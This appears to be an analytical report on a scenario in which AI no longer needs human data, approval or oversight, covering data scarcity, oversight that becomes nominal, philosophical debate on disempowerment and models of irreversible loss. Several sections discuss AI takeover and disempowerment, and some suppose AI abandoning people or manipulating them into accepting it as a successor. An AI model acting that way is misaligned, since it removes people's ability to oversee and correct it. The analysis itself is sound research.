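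Even a person's body can supply useful data. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, suggest that AI agents could learn from whether a user enjoyed a cake, how tired she felt after exercise or how much her head hurt. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error from rewards. For an agent designed to improve someone's fitness, those rewards could be based on her heart rate, sleep and step count, and her heart rate would be informative even while she slept.

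### How long would AI need human data?

Developers are closer to using up human text than anything else people supply. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimate the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, after adjusting for quality and for how often developers can reuse it. The largest training datasets at the time typically held around 10 trillion tokens, and datasets had been growing about 2.4-fold a year. If those trends continued, developers would use a dataset as large as the whole stock between 2026 and 2032, with 2028 as the median estimate. They would reach that point about a year earlier if they trained models on much more text than is optimal for training, which makes the finished models cheaper to run.

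According to Fortune (2024), the same researchers first forecast in 2022 that high-quality text would run out in 2026, but developers have since found ways to get more out of the data they have. In *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, Epoch AI still expects that human text might run out before 2030, but it doesn't expect data as a whole to run out by then. Images, video and audio might increase the stock of public data tenfold or more, although how much they would improve AI's most valuable abilities is uncertain.

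Old text also stays useful after new text runs out. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* cites findings that training a model on the same text up to about four times works almost as well as training it on new text, though the benefit of further repetition falls quickly. OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data* disputes claims by Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that developers have already reached the limit of available data, and points out that almost all of these models learned from the public web.

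But private text would not postpone the limit for long. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media platforms and messaging apps each hold roughly a quadrillion tokens. Using all of it would gravely violate privacy and give developers only about another year and a half, because their demand for text grows so fast.

Paying people to write more would hardly help either. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours every day would produce 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. By early 2024, OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day, or about 36 trillion a year. That is about half of what the typists would produce, though much of the models' text may have been useless for training.

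Developers can now generate a very large amount of data from a small amount of human data. Epoch AI gives the example of DeepSeek's R1, a model whose training in reasoning is thought to have used tens of millions of tokens of human data, from which the system generated trillions. According to Silver and Sutton, AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that proves mathematical theorems, began with about 100,000 formal proofs based on human work and generated 100 million more. In *Model Collapse*, an essay on art and AI, Boutet de Monvel (2026) claims that today's leading models still need a regular supply of new human material, but doesn't test this.

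Silver and Sutton think human data will become a small part of what AI learns from, mainly because human judgement limits any system that depends on it. If experts reward an agent only for experiments they consider promising, it can't learn to propose a better one that they would dismiss, but it could if it ran the experiments and measured the results. They add that an agent trained on human reasoning from 1,000 years ago would have explained physical events in religious terms, and that people got beyond such explanations by testing their ideas against the world. According to Physics World, Silver also argued in a talk in Heidelberg that existing human knowledge can't show AI how to solve problems for itself.

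Silver and Sutton's case is strongest where a computer can check the answer. Software can verify AlphaProof's proofs, but there is no comparable test of whether an agent has written a good school curriculum. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier systems of this kind mastered games and simulations but not open-ended problems. To address this, they propose a reward that combines signals from the world according to what the user wants, and adapts to her feedback on how satisfied she is. Even then, she would supply only a goal and occasional feedback, and the agent would learn almost everything else for itself.

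People disagree about how quickly this could happen. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that AI systems doing AI research could invent a way of learning that needs no more examples of a job than a person does. Developers might then gather enough data for the whole economy in a few months. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* replies that such stories ignore many difficulties that would slow progress significantly. Neither position has been tested, because nobody has built a system that learns this way.

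In the meantime, Epoch AI expects developers to pay more for some kinds of human data: hard problems with answers that are easy to check, data that improves a model's style and tone, and specialist data that takes rare skills or equipment to collect. But people who write hard problems are contributing thinking that affects what AI can do, so a world with a thriving market for such work would not yet be in Ghost-H. If that market disappeared, the data people supplied would mostly come from their behaviour, preferences and bodies.

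### Should people be paid for their data?

In *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (2018), Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues argue that companies treat data as capital, a by-product that users leave behind and companies may keep. They would prefer to treat it as labour and pay the people who produce it. Payment might encourage people to supply better data, and could give them an income and a sense of being useful as AI took over other work. Individual users have little bargaining power, so unions would negotiate for them.

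Companies already pay for data, but the money often doesn't go to the people who created it. In 2024 Reuters reported that Google would pay Reddit, a discussion site, about $60 million a year for access to its users' posts. Split equally among the roughly 73 million people who used Reddit daily at the time, that would have been about 80 cents each a year. Experts who write problems for AI developers earn far more, but there are few of them.

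One person's data is usually worth little because other people's data can replace it. Suppose a supermarket wants to know whether the residents of a street would buy fresh fish. Once it has the shopping records of 50 households, it can make a good guess about the 51st without paying for its records. Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022) use a mathematical model in *Too Much Data* to show how this lowers the price of data. If someone's neighbours have already revealed most of what a company wants to know about her, she has little left to sell and little reason to refuse a low price.

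A union could solve part of this problem by bargaining for the whole street. It would have more power over new data than old, because a strike doesn't remove what a model has already learned. Its power would also depend on how badly AI developers needed data that only its members could supply. A union of surgeons who record difficult operations might do well for years, but people who wrote ordinary web pages before 2024 would have hardly anything to withhold.

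Payment might also keep some people thinking, depending on what it was for. If a developer paid a programmer for a clear explanation of a rare fault, she would have a reason to trace the fault herself. Payment for her heart rate data would give her an income but no influence over what the system did with the data.

### Approval without control

People's approval can be valuable even when it doesn't improve a decision. A hospital might keep a doctor who never improves on its AI system's plans, because the law requires her signature or because patients want a person to be responsible. Better AI alone wouldn't remove either reason, so demand for signatures could outlast demand for human judgement.

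The best-known legal duty of this kind is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act. It requires developers to design "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against trusting it too readily, override its output and stop it. This duty was due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law postponed the high-risk duties, as The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for systems in listed uses such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety laws already cover.

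Article 14 gives people the means to intervene, but it doesn't specify how many errors they must catch. An employer could give a recruiter the training, the information and a working override button, but her oversight would still be nominal if she accepted every recommendation, right or wrong.

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, examined 41 policies on human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He concluded that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them. They often miss an algorithm's errors, and when they overrule it they often make the decision worse. He also argued that oversight can do harm by making a faulty system seem acceptable. A government might face strong opposition if it let an algorithm decide who gets welfare payments, but much less if it promised that an official would check each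 decision. Green proposed requiring agencies to show that their planned oversight works before they adopt a system.

Human overseers sometimes change very few of an algorithm's decisions. From 2014, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result, but did so in fewer than one case in 100, according to the research organisation AlgorithmWatch. That figure alone doesn't prove the clerks had stopped thinking, since they would also have changed few results if the algorithm had nearly always been right.

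More recently, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examined a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their output with AI within a year. Output was measured by the number of pull requests, which are proposed changes to the company's code. The study covered 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90% of new pull requests as written by AI.

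The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The company handled the difference mostly by having AI review pull requests.

| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
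| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

People commented on more code than before, even though their share of the checking fell, because the total number of pull requests grew. For every 100 pull requests the company had before, it later had about 310. The number with a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65, while the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

He and colleagues found no sign that quality had suddenly dropped. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow a change written by AI with a bug fix than with a new feature. These are rough measures, and they could miss security holes or code that will be hard to maintain. If quality did hold up, the company may have stopped reviewing code that human review never improved, or the AI reviewers may have caught what people used to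 catch. In either case, human review would have made little difference to the code that people stopped reviewing.

The study doesn't show that the remaining reviews were a formality, since a reviewer who approves a change without comment may have read it carefully and found nothing wrong. When He and colleagues compared changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month, those written by AI got about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first review to approval. But they didn't go through more rounds of revision, and the study didn't measure how often a reviewer's comment changed the code. OpenAI's finding that people intervened in more than half of its agents' longer successful tasks is better evidence that human oversight still has an effect, at least in research. This report has no comparable figures for loans, welfare or medical treatment.

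People who approve decisions they don't control can still take the blame for them. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Here the person absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software had detected her more than five seconds earlier but failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking. The safety driver had been looking at her phone. Prosecutors charged her but not Uber, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment. She was at fault, but Uber had asked her to watch a machine for hours in case it failed, which people are bad at.

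In Ghost-H, taking the blame might become a job. A clinic could pay a doctor to countersign treatment plans so that patients had someone to sue, and her salary would reflect her legal risk rather than her medical judgement.

A compulsory signature gives the person who signs some power. If all the doctors in a country refused to sign, no patient could start treatment, however good the AI was. Their threat would be weaker if the law let anyone sign, because clinics could hire replacements in a day. Allowing only qualified doctors to sign strengthens the threat and gives some people a reason to keep studying medicine.

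But the law that creates this power can also remove it. If the doctors' signatures never changed a treatment, they would only add delay and expense, and clinics could use that to argue for abolishing the requirement. The software company in He and colleagues' study took a similar step on its own when, late in the study period, it began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval.

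### What if AI needed none of these?

The town's residents could still be comfortable even if AI systems traded mostly with one another, learned from their own experiments and acted without needing a person's signature. Infants and people with severe illnesses supply little that anyone needs, but others care for them out of love or duty, and the law protects them. Ghost-H could last in the same way if AI systems reliably aimed to look after people, or followed laws that required it.

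Horses are a less reassuring comparison. The United States had more than 20 million horses and mules around 1915 but only about three million by 1960, after tractors and lorries took over their work. Unlike horses, people can own property, vote and decide what kind of machines to build, so their position once AI no longer needs them depends on the arrangements they make while they still have influence.

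A company that needs people's attention or data has a reason not to drive them away. If it needed nothing from them, it could keep making small cuts to their payments without losing anything. The scenario could continue for a long time under these conditions, but if something disrupted it, such as a change in the law or a fault in the AI systems' goals, nothing would restore it.

A system that looks after people will always need to know about their pain and pleasure, but only because it already aims to look after them. Silver and Sutton also list profit and energy consumption among the signals that could serve as rewards. A system that pursued only those would lose nothing if people stopped reporting how they felt.

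## Would it be a catastrophe if people lived well?

Suppose the arrangements people make while they still have influence turn out well. AI systems look after the town's residents reliably and tell them the truth. Nobody is poor, serious illness is rare, and almost everyone tells pollsters that life is good. But the residents' thinking has no effect on what anyone learns or decides.

Someone who calls this a catastrophe might mean that the residents' lives lack something important, or that the world has turned out much worse than it could have, however happy the residents are. Either loss would have to outweigh a large benefit, since hundreds of millions of people now live in extreme poverty and would be far better off in the town.

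### Decisions that residents can't contest

One complaint is that the residents no longer govern themselves. Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), calls a system an "algocracy" if algorithms structure and limit what people can do, as prices do in a market and regulations do in a bureaucracy, even if no machine has seized power.

Governments back their tax demands and prison sentences with force, so they need legitimacy, which is the right to exercise authority over people. Danaher argues that a procedure is legitimate only if people can take part in it and understand it. Growing reliance on algorithms makes both harder and so threatens legitimacy.

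He bases this on the philosopher David Estlund's discussion of "epistocracy", or rule by those who know best. If good results make a government legitimate, and some people know better than others how to get them, it seems that those people should rule. Estlund rejects this because a government must be able to justify its procedures to people in terms they can understand. A doctor may be right about her neighbour's diet, but that doesn't entitle her to lock his fridge.

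Danaher uses Amazon's warehouses to illustrate the problem. Software there puts each new item on whichever shelf has room. Workers know that this saves space, but they can't find anything without the software. He thinks such a general understanding isn't enough when a government uses force. A taxpayer under investigation should be able to examine the factors that made an algorithm pick her, not just be told that it catches more tax evaders than officials do.

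AI may have become better at meeting the half of this demand that concerns understanding. A chatbot could answer her questions about the town's budget all evening, and if its answers were accurate, she might understand the budget better than most councillors do today. But in Ghost-H she still couldn't change the budget or take part in decisions about it.

Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, argues that opacity makes a government illegitimate only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of duties rulers owe the public. Algorithms don't seem to have such duties in the relevant sense, so the standards people apply to human rulers have less force against them. Volkov concludes that critics of algocracy need a new argument. They could reply that the people who install an algorithm have duties even if the algorithm doesn't. This reply works well when a council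 bought its budgeting system last year, but it is weaker when the buyers lived generations ago.

Each resident may also have had very little influence to lose. Andrew Gelman, Nate Silver and Aaron Edlin estimated that the average American voter had about a one in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election. Someone who gave up that chance in exchange for better hospitals might think it a good deal. But voters together can remove a government, and they would lose that power if everyone made the same exchange.

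Even if self-government matters, people have to weigh it against other things. Danaher thinks legitimacy depends on results as well as procedures, and he accepts that algorithms can bring large benefits. They already predict some things better than human experts, they can find tax evaders that an understaffed agency would miss, and careful designers might make them less prejudiced than officials. Suppose eight residents a year would die on the town's roads if people planned them, but only two die under the AI's plan. Self-government in road planning would then mean six more deaths a year. Danaher's argument gives a reason to think that losing self-government is bad, but it doesn't show that the loss is bad enough to make the town a catastrophe.

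Some of the resistance to Ghost-H could be a preference for what people are used to. Bostrom and Ord proposed a "reversal test" for this kind of bias. Someone who thinks it would be bad either to reduce or to increase something needs to explain why the present amount is right. Few people want passengers to have more control over how pilots fly, or patients to choose their own doses of anaesthetic. Someone who opposes any further loss of human control therefore needs to explain why the present level is right. But a total loss differs from a partial one, because people can use a little influence to get more, but without any they have to wait for someone to give it to them.

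### The experience machine

In *The Experience Machine* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick gave the best-known argument that a happy life can lack something important. He imagined a machine that could give people any experience they wanted. Someone floating in its tank would believe she was writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thought most people would refuse to plug in for life, because they want to do things as well as feel that they are doing them, to be a certain kind of person, and to be in contact with a reality that nobody has made up for them.

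The town's residents aren't in this position, because nobody is deceiving them. Their friends are real, and a resident who wins at chess has beaten a real opponent. They know that AI writes the budget. In a later version, Nozick described a man whose friends only pretend to admire his art and whose wife is secretly unfaithful. A life like his might be worse than it feels, but the residents' beliefs about their own lives are true.

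Nozick's "result machine", a less famous device from the same discussion, fits them better. It would produce in the world any result that its user would have produced. Nozick found it disturbing that such machines would live people's lives for them. In the town, children get the school their parents would have built, or a better one, but their parents have no part in it.

Nozick wanted people to explore reality, respond to it, change it and create new things. The residents can explore and respond as much as they like, and they still change the world around them when they plant gardens and bring up children. They can't make a discovery that anyone needs or design a school that anyone will build. That is a real loss for a scientist or an architect, but many people today have never done either and don't regard their lives as failures. A nurse might lose more, because patients now depend on what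 she notices.

Nozick's judgement about the machine is also open to doubt. *The Experience Machine* (Bramble, 2016) reviews several objections to it. People might refuse to plug in because they fear that the machine will break down, or because they prefer the life they know. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested the second explanation by asking 72 American undergraduates to imagine that they were already in the machine. Of those told nothing about their real lives, 54% wanted to leave. Only 13% did when told that they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison. Of those told that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco, half chose to stay. The groups were small, but many of these students didn't seem to value reality above everything else.

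Bramble replies that what people would choose is irrelevant. Nozick used the choice to prompt a judgement about what is best for someone, and people can make that judgement directly about a stranger in a machine that never fails. Most still think the stranger is missing something.

A more serious objection concerns where that judgement comes from. Bramble cites the philosopher Roger Crisp, who suggests that early humans who cared about accomplishment became better hunters and so gained food and status. People today may have inherited this attitude, and would then believe that achievement is good in itself whether or not it is. This objection could be especially strong in Ghost-H, where people would no longer need to achieve anything to eat. Their wish to be useful might be like a taste for sugar, which helped their ancestors survive but has since become a nuisance.

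But evolution also gave people their love of pleasure and their fear of pain. If an evolutionary origin discredits one judgement about what makes life good, it may discredit them all. Bramble asks critics like Crisp to say which judgements would still be credible. Without an answer, it is hard to deny that achievement is valuable while accepting that pleasure is.

### Games and life without useful work

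The philosopher Bernard Suits thought people could achieve a great deal without being useful. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), he defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer could carry the ball to the hole and drop it in, but she accepts rules that make the task harder because she wants to play golf.

Suits's main character is the grasshopper from Aesop's fable, who plays all summer while the ant works. The Grasshopper imagines a Utopia where machines supply everything people need, and argues that people there would spend their lives playing games. Some of these games would look like work. A man could build a house by hand even though he could have one at once by asking. A scientist could investigate a question without looking up the recorded answer, just as someone doing a crossword avoids looking at the solution. Both would need skill and might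 fail, so both could achieve something.

This answers much of Nozick's complaint, but Suits wasn't sure it was enough. Near the end of the book, the Grasshopper has a vision of Utopia's future, in which people decide that a life made up only of games is hardly worth living. They persuade themselves that handmade houses are better and that old scientific problems need solving again. Then they ban the machines, and eventually they forget that they were ever playing. If Suits was right, games would satisfy people only as long as they didn't mind that nothing depended on the outcome.

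Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) considers a "post-instrumental" world in which nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose. Hammerton's review of the book, also titled *Deep Utopia* (2024), explains that Bostrom distinguishes two degrees of redundancy. In "shallow redundancy", machines do people's jobs, and society needs a culture that teaches people to enjoy art, sport, nature and conversation. In "deep redundancy", effort has no practical point even in private life. People would not need to exercise or study, because tiny robots could keep them fit while they slept and AI could put a new language straight into their brains.

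Ghost-H requires less than deep redundancy. A resident who wants to speak Italian may still have to learn the verbs, and one who wants strong legs may have to climb hills. These efforts would change their own lives but not what their society knew or decided. Other activities keep their value because of who does them. For example, a grandfather wouldn't swap his granddaughter's drawing for a better one by a machine.

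Hammerton reports that Bostrom is optimistic even about deep redundancy. People could feel intense pleasure and experience great beauty, and AI could set them challenging tasks, which Bostrom calls "artificial purpose". The philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory poses a harder problem. Under this theory, a meaningful life must be directed towards the good in a way that produces value, and nobody could meet this condition if AI would have produced the same value anyway. Bostrom answers that people could still love and appreciate what is good, and asks why that wouldn't be enough.

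As Hammerton points out, Bostrom offers a plausible theory on which such a life has meaning but doesn't defend it systematically against its rivals. He also doesn't explain how much pleasure or beauty would make up for a loss of meaning. The book therefore makes a stronger case that Ghost-H could be a good life than that it would lack nothing important.

History offers only partial evidence. Aristocrats often lived well without paid work, but many of them governed and so had plenty of influence. Retired people are a closer comparison. Many are content even though nobody asks for their advice any more, but most can look back on decades when people asked for it.

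### Children and pets

Children can live very well without influencing how the world is run. Adults choose their schools and pay for their food, and nobody thinks a happy childhood is a tragedy because the child had no say in economic policy. A much-loved dog has even less influence and may have an excellent life.

Danaher's *The Rise of the Robots and the Crisis of Moral Patiency* uses the comparison with children as a warning. A moral agent can take responsibility for what it does. A moral patient can suffer or benefit and has a claim on others' care, but doesn't set moral goals of its own. Adults are both, and Danaher thinks robots and AI could encourage them to behave more like patients. His example is the film *WALL-E*, in which friendly robots carry people around a spaceship on motorised chairs and bring them endless junk food and entertainment. He regards the film as satire, but thinks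 a milder version of this passivity is a realistic risk.

Chan replies in *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence and the Crisis of Moral Passivity* that Danaher needs to support two assumptions: that AI will be friendly, and that people will mostly give in to the temptation to rely on it too much. In the comfortable town, the first assumption holds but the second may not. Its residents could leave the budget to AI and still decide for themselves whether to forgive a brother or keep a difficult promise. Danaher's worry applies to them only if they let AI make those decisions too.

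The comparison with children is flawed because childhood usually leads to adulthood. Few parents would keep a happy ten-year-old at that age forever, even if they could guarantee her happiness, because they would think she was missing the chance to run her own life. But adults in the town do run much of their own lives, so they are not simply children who never grow up.

A dog that never votes isn't missing anything it could have had, but a woman who could have been a fine legislator may be missing a great deal. Suppose her descendants gradually lose the ability to understand legislation. Each generation has less unused ability and so seems less deprived, until the town's residents are as well suited to their lives as dogs are to theirs. It would be odd to conclude that the town had solved its problem by making people less capable. One way to avoid this conclusion is to say that the harm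 lies in the change from one kind of humanity to another, even if nobody who lives afterwards is worse off than they could have been.

Pets also depend on what their owners want. People have bred bulldogs with faces so flat that many of the dogs struggle to breathe, even though their owners are often devoted to them. An AI's preferences could similarly harm a society in its care, even if the AI was fond of that society.

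### Living on the goodwill of AI

The residents can't check what AI does, and they couldn't resist if it stopped looking after them. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay about a future in which people live well but never regain control, gives reasons to think AI might go on looking after them. A very advanced AI civilisation could keep people comfortable with a trivial share of its resources, so it would need to care about them only slightly. People would probably do the same for a civilisation of intelligent octopuses if it took almost no resources and carried no risk. AI would also have no reason to exploit people as farmers exploit animals, because it would need nothing from them.

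One reader replied that the balance is fragile, because AI that valued people even a little less might let them die out. Another mentioned the analogy that leaving enough sunlight for the Earth might take as small a share of AI's wealth as a few dollars would of a billionaire's, but billionaires don't give everyone a few dollars. The essay's defence is that billionaires can't afford to grant every such request, whereas AI could easily provide for humanity, which would be a single, conspicuous case.

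Even a small risk adds up if it never goes away. If AI had a one in 1,000 chance each year of abandoning people, the town would have about a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years. If the yearly risk were one in 10,000, it would have about a 90% chance. Nobody knows which of these yearly risks is closer to the real one.

People aren't safe now either. In *The Precipice*, Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe over the next century at about one in six, or roughly 0.18% a year, although AI accounts for the largest part. If that guess is right, people might be safer under a guardian with a one in 1,000 chance of failing than they are today. But people today can reduce their risks, for example by controlling dangerous pathogens, while the residents would have to accept whatever risk the AI left them.

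Some philosophers think dependence is bad even if nothing ever goes wrong. Philip Pettit argues that a slave with a kind master isn't free, because the master could interfere at any time and the slave has to rely on his kindness. By this standard the residents aren't free, however well AI treats them.

The force of this depends on what AI is like. Everyone depends on the sun, but nobody is its slave, because the sun can't decide to stop shining. An AI that had no goals of its own and couldn't change how it treated people might be more like the sun than a master, but one that could reconsider its attitude to people would be much closer to a master, even if it never did.

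### Lost potential and AI successors

The case for calling the town an existential catastrophe depends more on what humanity could otherwise have become than on the residents' lives. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* cites an estimate that about four billion galaxies are within reach of a civilisation setting out from Earth. If AI took nearly all of them and left people a single star, the residents could still have beautiful homes and long lives, but they could never become anything that needed more than one star's matter and energy.

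Galaxies matter only if somebody does something valuable with them, and it isn't obvious that people have to be the ones who do it. Ord explains in *The Precipice* that he focuses on humanity because humans are the only beings known to respond to moral reasons. He adds that if people create new kinds of moral agents, "humanity" in his definition should include them. So a future in which AI makes all the decisions isn't automatically a catastrophe under his definition. The AI systems might realise humanity's potential themselves if they understood moral reasons and acted on them, but that potential would be lost if they only optimised targets that somebody set long ago.

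*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* takes a similar but stricter view. Its "future of humanity" can include minds that were never human, but it excludes alien AI systems unless those who belong to that future would, on reflection, accept them as a good part of it. This leaves people with one last important decision, whether to recognise AI as their successor, which they would have to make while they were still competent to judge it. AI that was good at persuasion could get their approval without deserving it.

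Others have welcomed the idea that AI might succeed humanity. The roboticist Hans Moravec called future machines our "mind children" in a 1988 book of that name, and the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued in a 2023 talk that people should prepare for succession and not resist it. Parents don't usually think their lives have failed when their children go on to do more than they did. On this view, Ghost-H could be like a comfortable retirement, because humanity would already have passed on what it valued most.

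Parents know that their children are conscious, though, and nobody knows whether AI systems are. If AI systems feel nothing, they could fill four billion galaxies with activity that has no value for anyone. They may also care about the wrong things. Even if a future under AI were 90% as good as the best one people could have directed, the missing 10% would hold far more value than everything that has ever happened on Earth.

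That calculation assumes that people would have directed the future well, and their record is mixed. They abolished legal slavery almost everywhere, but they keep billions of animals in factory farms. AI might treat animals better than people ever would, in which case a future under human control could be the worse one. The argument from lost potential therefore depends on the least certain assumptions, although it has the most at stake.

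### Does the residents' contentment settle it?

The residents say their lives are good, and a critic needs a reason not to believe them. The political theorist Jon Elster offered one in *Sour Grapes* (1983). In Aesop's fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides they are probably sour. Elster called this an "adaptive preference", one that people form by unknowingly adjusting their wishes to what they can get. The residents may say they don't want political influence because they have no chance of getting it.

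In a village in southern India, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum met women who were severely malnourished and had no reliable supply of clean water. They had apparently felt no anger about their situation until a government programme taught them about it. Nussbaum thinks their earlier acceptance is no reason to believe their lives were going well.

Critics find it patronising to overrule people about their own lives. The philosopher Harriet Baber argues that many people whose preferences look adaptive are only making the best of bad options, and would choose something better if they could. People without disabilities have often assumed that disabled people who say they are happy must be fooling themselves. If outsiders can dismiss any report of happiness from a life they wouldn't want, nobody could persuade them that it is a good life.

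The residents also differ from the women Nussbaum met. Almost everyone agrees that malnutrition is bad, so there was good reason to distrust the women's acceptance of it before asking how they came to accept it. But people disagree about whether it is bad to have no influence on public decisions. A critic who dismisses the residents' contentment as adaptive must first show that influence is worth wanting, and will need one of the other arguments to do that.

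We might learn more by giving the residents a choice. Elster suggested that a preference is less suspect if the person was free to do otherwise. The philosopher John Stuart Mill thought that the best judges of two ways of living are people who know both. The town could hand real decisions back to its residents for ten years and then ask whether they wanted to keep making them. If they had learned to run the town reasonably well and still preferred to leave it to AI, their contentment would deserve a lot of weight.

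The trial of self-government would be fair only if the residents were competent. Residents who had never seen a budget might have ten miserable years and vote to return to AI rule because they had never found out what governing well was like. They would also have to choose the trial themselves. If AI forced them to govern themselves for their own good, it would be overruling their judgement yet again.

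### Which version does each position condemn?

The versions of Ghost-H differ in whether people could still reason well about public decisions (competence) and whether the results would still follow their decisions (authority).

| Position | Residents have competence and unused authority | Competence but no authority | Authority but no competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danaher on self-government | Probably acceptable, if they can understand and take part | Illegitimate | Illegitimate, since they can't understand what they approve |
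| Nozick on achievement and reality | A partial loss | A partial loss | A partial loss, and greater if they can no longer achieve much in private |
| Ord on lost potential | Not yet a catastrophe, because they could change course | A catastrophe if permanent, unless AI realises the potential | A catastrophe if they can never relearn, unless AI realises the potential |
| Worry about goodwill | Some danger, because nobody is checking | Dangerous, because they can't act on what they notice | Dangerous, because they wouldn't notice |
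| Suits and Bostrom on the good life | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable, if they still have skills to enjoy |
| AI as a worthy successor | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Elster and Nussbaum on contentment | Good evidence that life is good | Weak evidence | Weak evidence |

All the objections in the last two columns would apply to a town whose residents had neither competence nor authority. Under the successor view, every version is acceptable, but only if the AI systems' own future is valuable. That view gives no support to a town whose machines merely maintain things.

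The version with competence and unused authority does best. The main remaining objections to it are the loss of achievement and the danger that nobody is checking. The residents could reduce that danger by reading the budget each year and stopping it if they found a serious fault. But their thinking would then affect the result, so the town would no longer be in Ghost-H.

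## Could the loss be prevented or reversed?

Leaving Ghost-H would be easy for residents who still had competence and authority. Residents who had lost either would have to regain it first, and there might be nobody able or willing to restore it.

### What would make the loss permanent?

Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish how much influence people have now from their chances of keeping or regaining it. H measures present agency on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (strong influence). Q is the probability that people avoid losing their agency for good, given that a hazardous process is under way, such as a steady transfer of decisions to AI.

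A patient under anaesthetic has an H of about zero, but her Q is close to 1 because she will almost certainly wake up. A town that still makes most of its own decisions could have a high H and a low Q if its only accountants were about to retire and nobody was training to replace them. A fall in H therefore doesn't show that the loss will be permanent, and Sienicki and Sienicki don't accept even a long period without recovery as proof. They give no method for measuring H or Q, so the distinction clarifies arguments but doesn't show how much danger anyone is in.

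To prevent the loss, people would need to keep what *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) defines as control at the scale of humanity, which is the collective capacity to set and reset the goals that determine what future people live in. Nobody is in charge of humanity, and it has survived many failures partly because its parts tend to fail in different ways. A town whose accounts collapse can borrow an accountant from the next town, but if every town relied on the same AI system, they might all lose their accountants in the same decade.

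### From delegation to a loss nobody can undo

In *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, Sahoo (2026) argues in more detail that the loss would be permanent. Policy myopia is the habit of dealing with visible crises and neglecting slower, larger dangers. Sahoo expects AI to make it worse by promoting whatever attracts attention. Officials then have to respond faster, human deliberation seems too slow, and institutions hand more decisions to AI. People who no longer deliberate lose the ability to do so, and without it they can't challenge what AI decides, even though they keep their votes and formal powers.

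Sahoo puts the loss of ability into an equation, given here in simpler notation:

next C = C × (1 − δD − α)

C is people's capacity to challenge and change AI's recommendations, and D is the share of decisions made without human deliberation. Sahoo sets δ, the yearly erosion from delegation, at 0.08. The last term, α, is 0.09 in years when people don't use their capacity and zero otherwise. If AI made every decision and people never used their capacity, they would lose 17% of it a year, or about half in four years. If AI made half the decisions and people kept using their capacity, they would lose 4% a year, or half in 17 years.

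Sahoo argues that below some threshold, institutions will no longer rebuild what they have lost, because the money for rebuilding could go to AI systems that already do the job. The model reaches this threshold after 15 to 20 years, or after 40 to 50 with slower erosion and 8 to 12 with faster erosion. Sahoo considers the outcome robust because it is the same in every version of the model.

But the equation makes that ending hard to avoid. It has no term for training, recruitment or practice, so capacity can stay level or fall but never rise. Suppose instead that capacity starts at 100, and that each year delegation removes 4% of what is left and schools add two points. Capacity then settles at 50. Whether a society recovers depends on how much it spends on teaching.

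The historical evidence is also weak. Sahoo reports that US federal spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, and from about 86% to 52% of all federal spending. The US government spent about $2.7 trillion in 2007, so $150 billion would have been closer to 5%. Sahoo acknowledges that the rates are uncertain and that one country's budget can't validate the model. Each step from delegation to helplessness is plausible, but little evidence supports the dates.

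Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026), in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, model people's mental abilities instead of institutions. They track the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems and the knowledge people build up partly by reasoning. AI can strengthen or weaken the effect of each on the other. Depending on the assumptions, ability declines smoothly or rises and falls in cycles. In one case, reasoning contributes less and less to knowledge, and past a certain point no stable healthy level of ability exists. In models of this kind, taking the AI away may not bring recovery if ability has fallen too far. Jolakoski and colleagues say that irreversible decline caused by AI "remains a modeling hypothesis".

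### Did reasoning decline before AI arrived?

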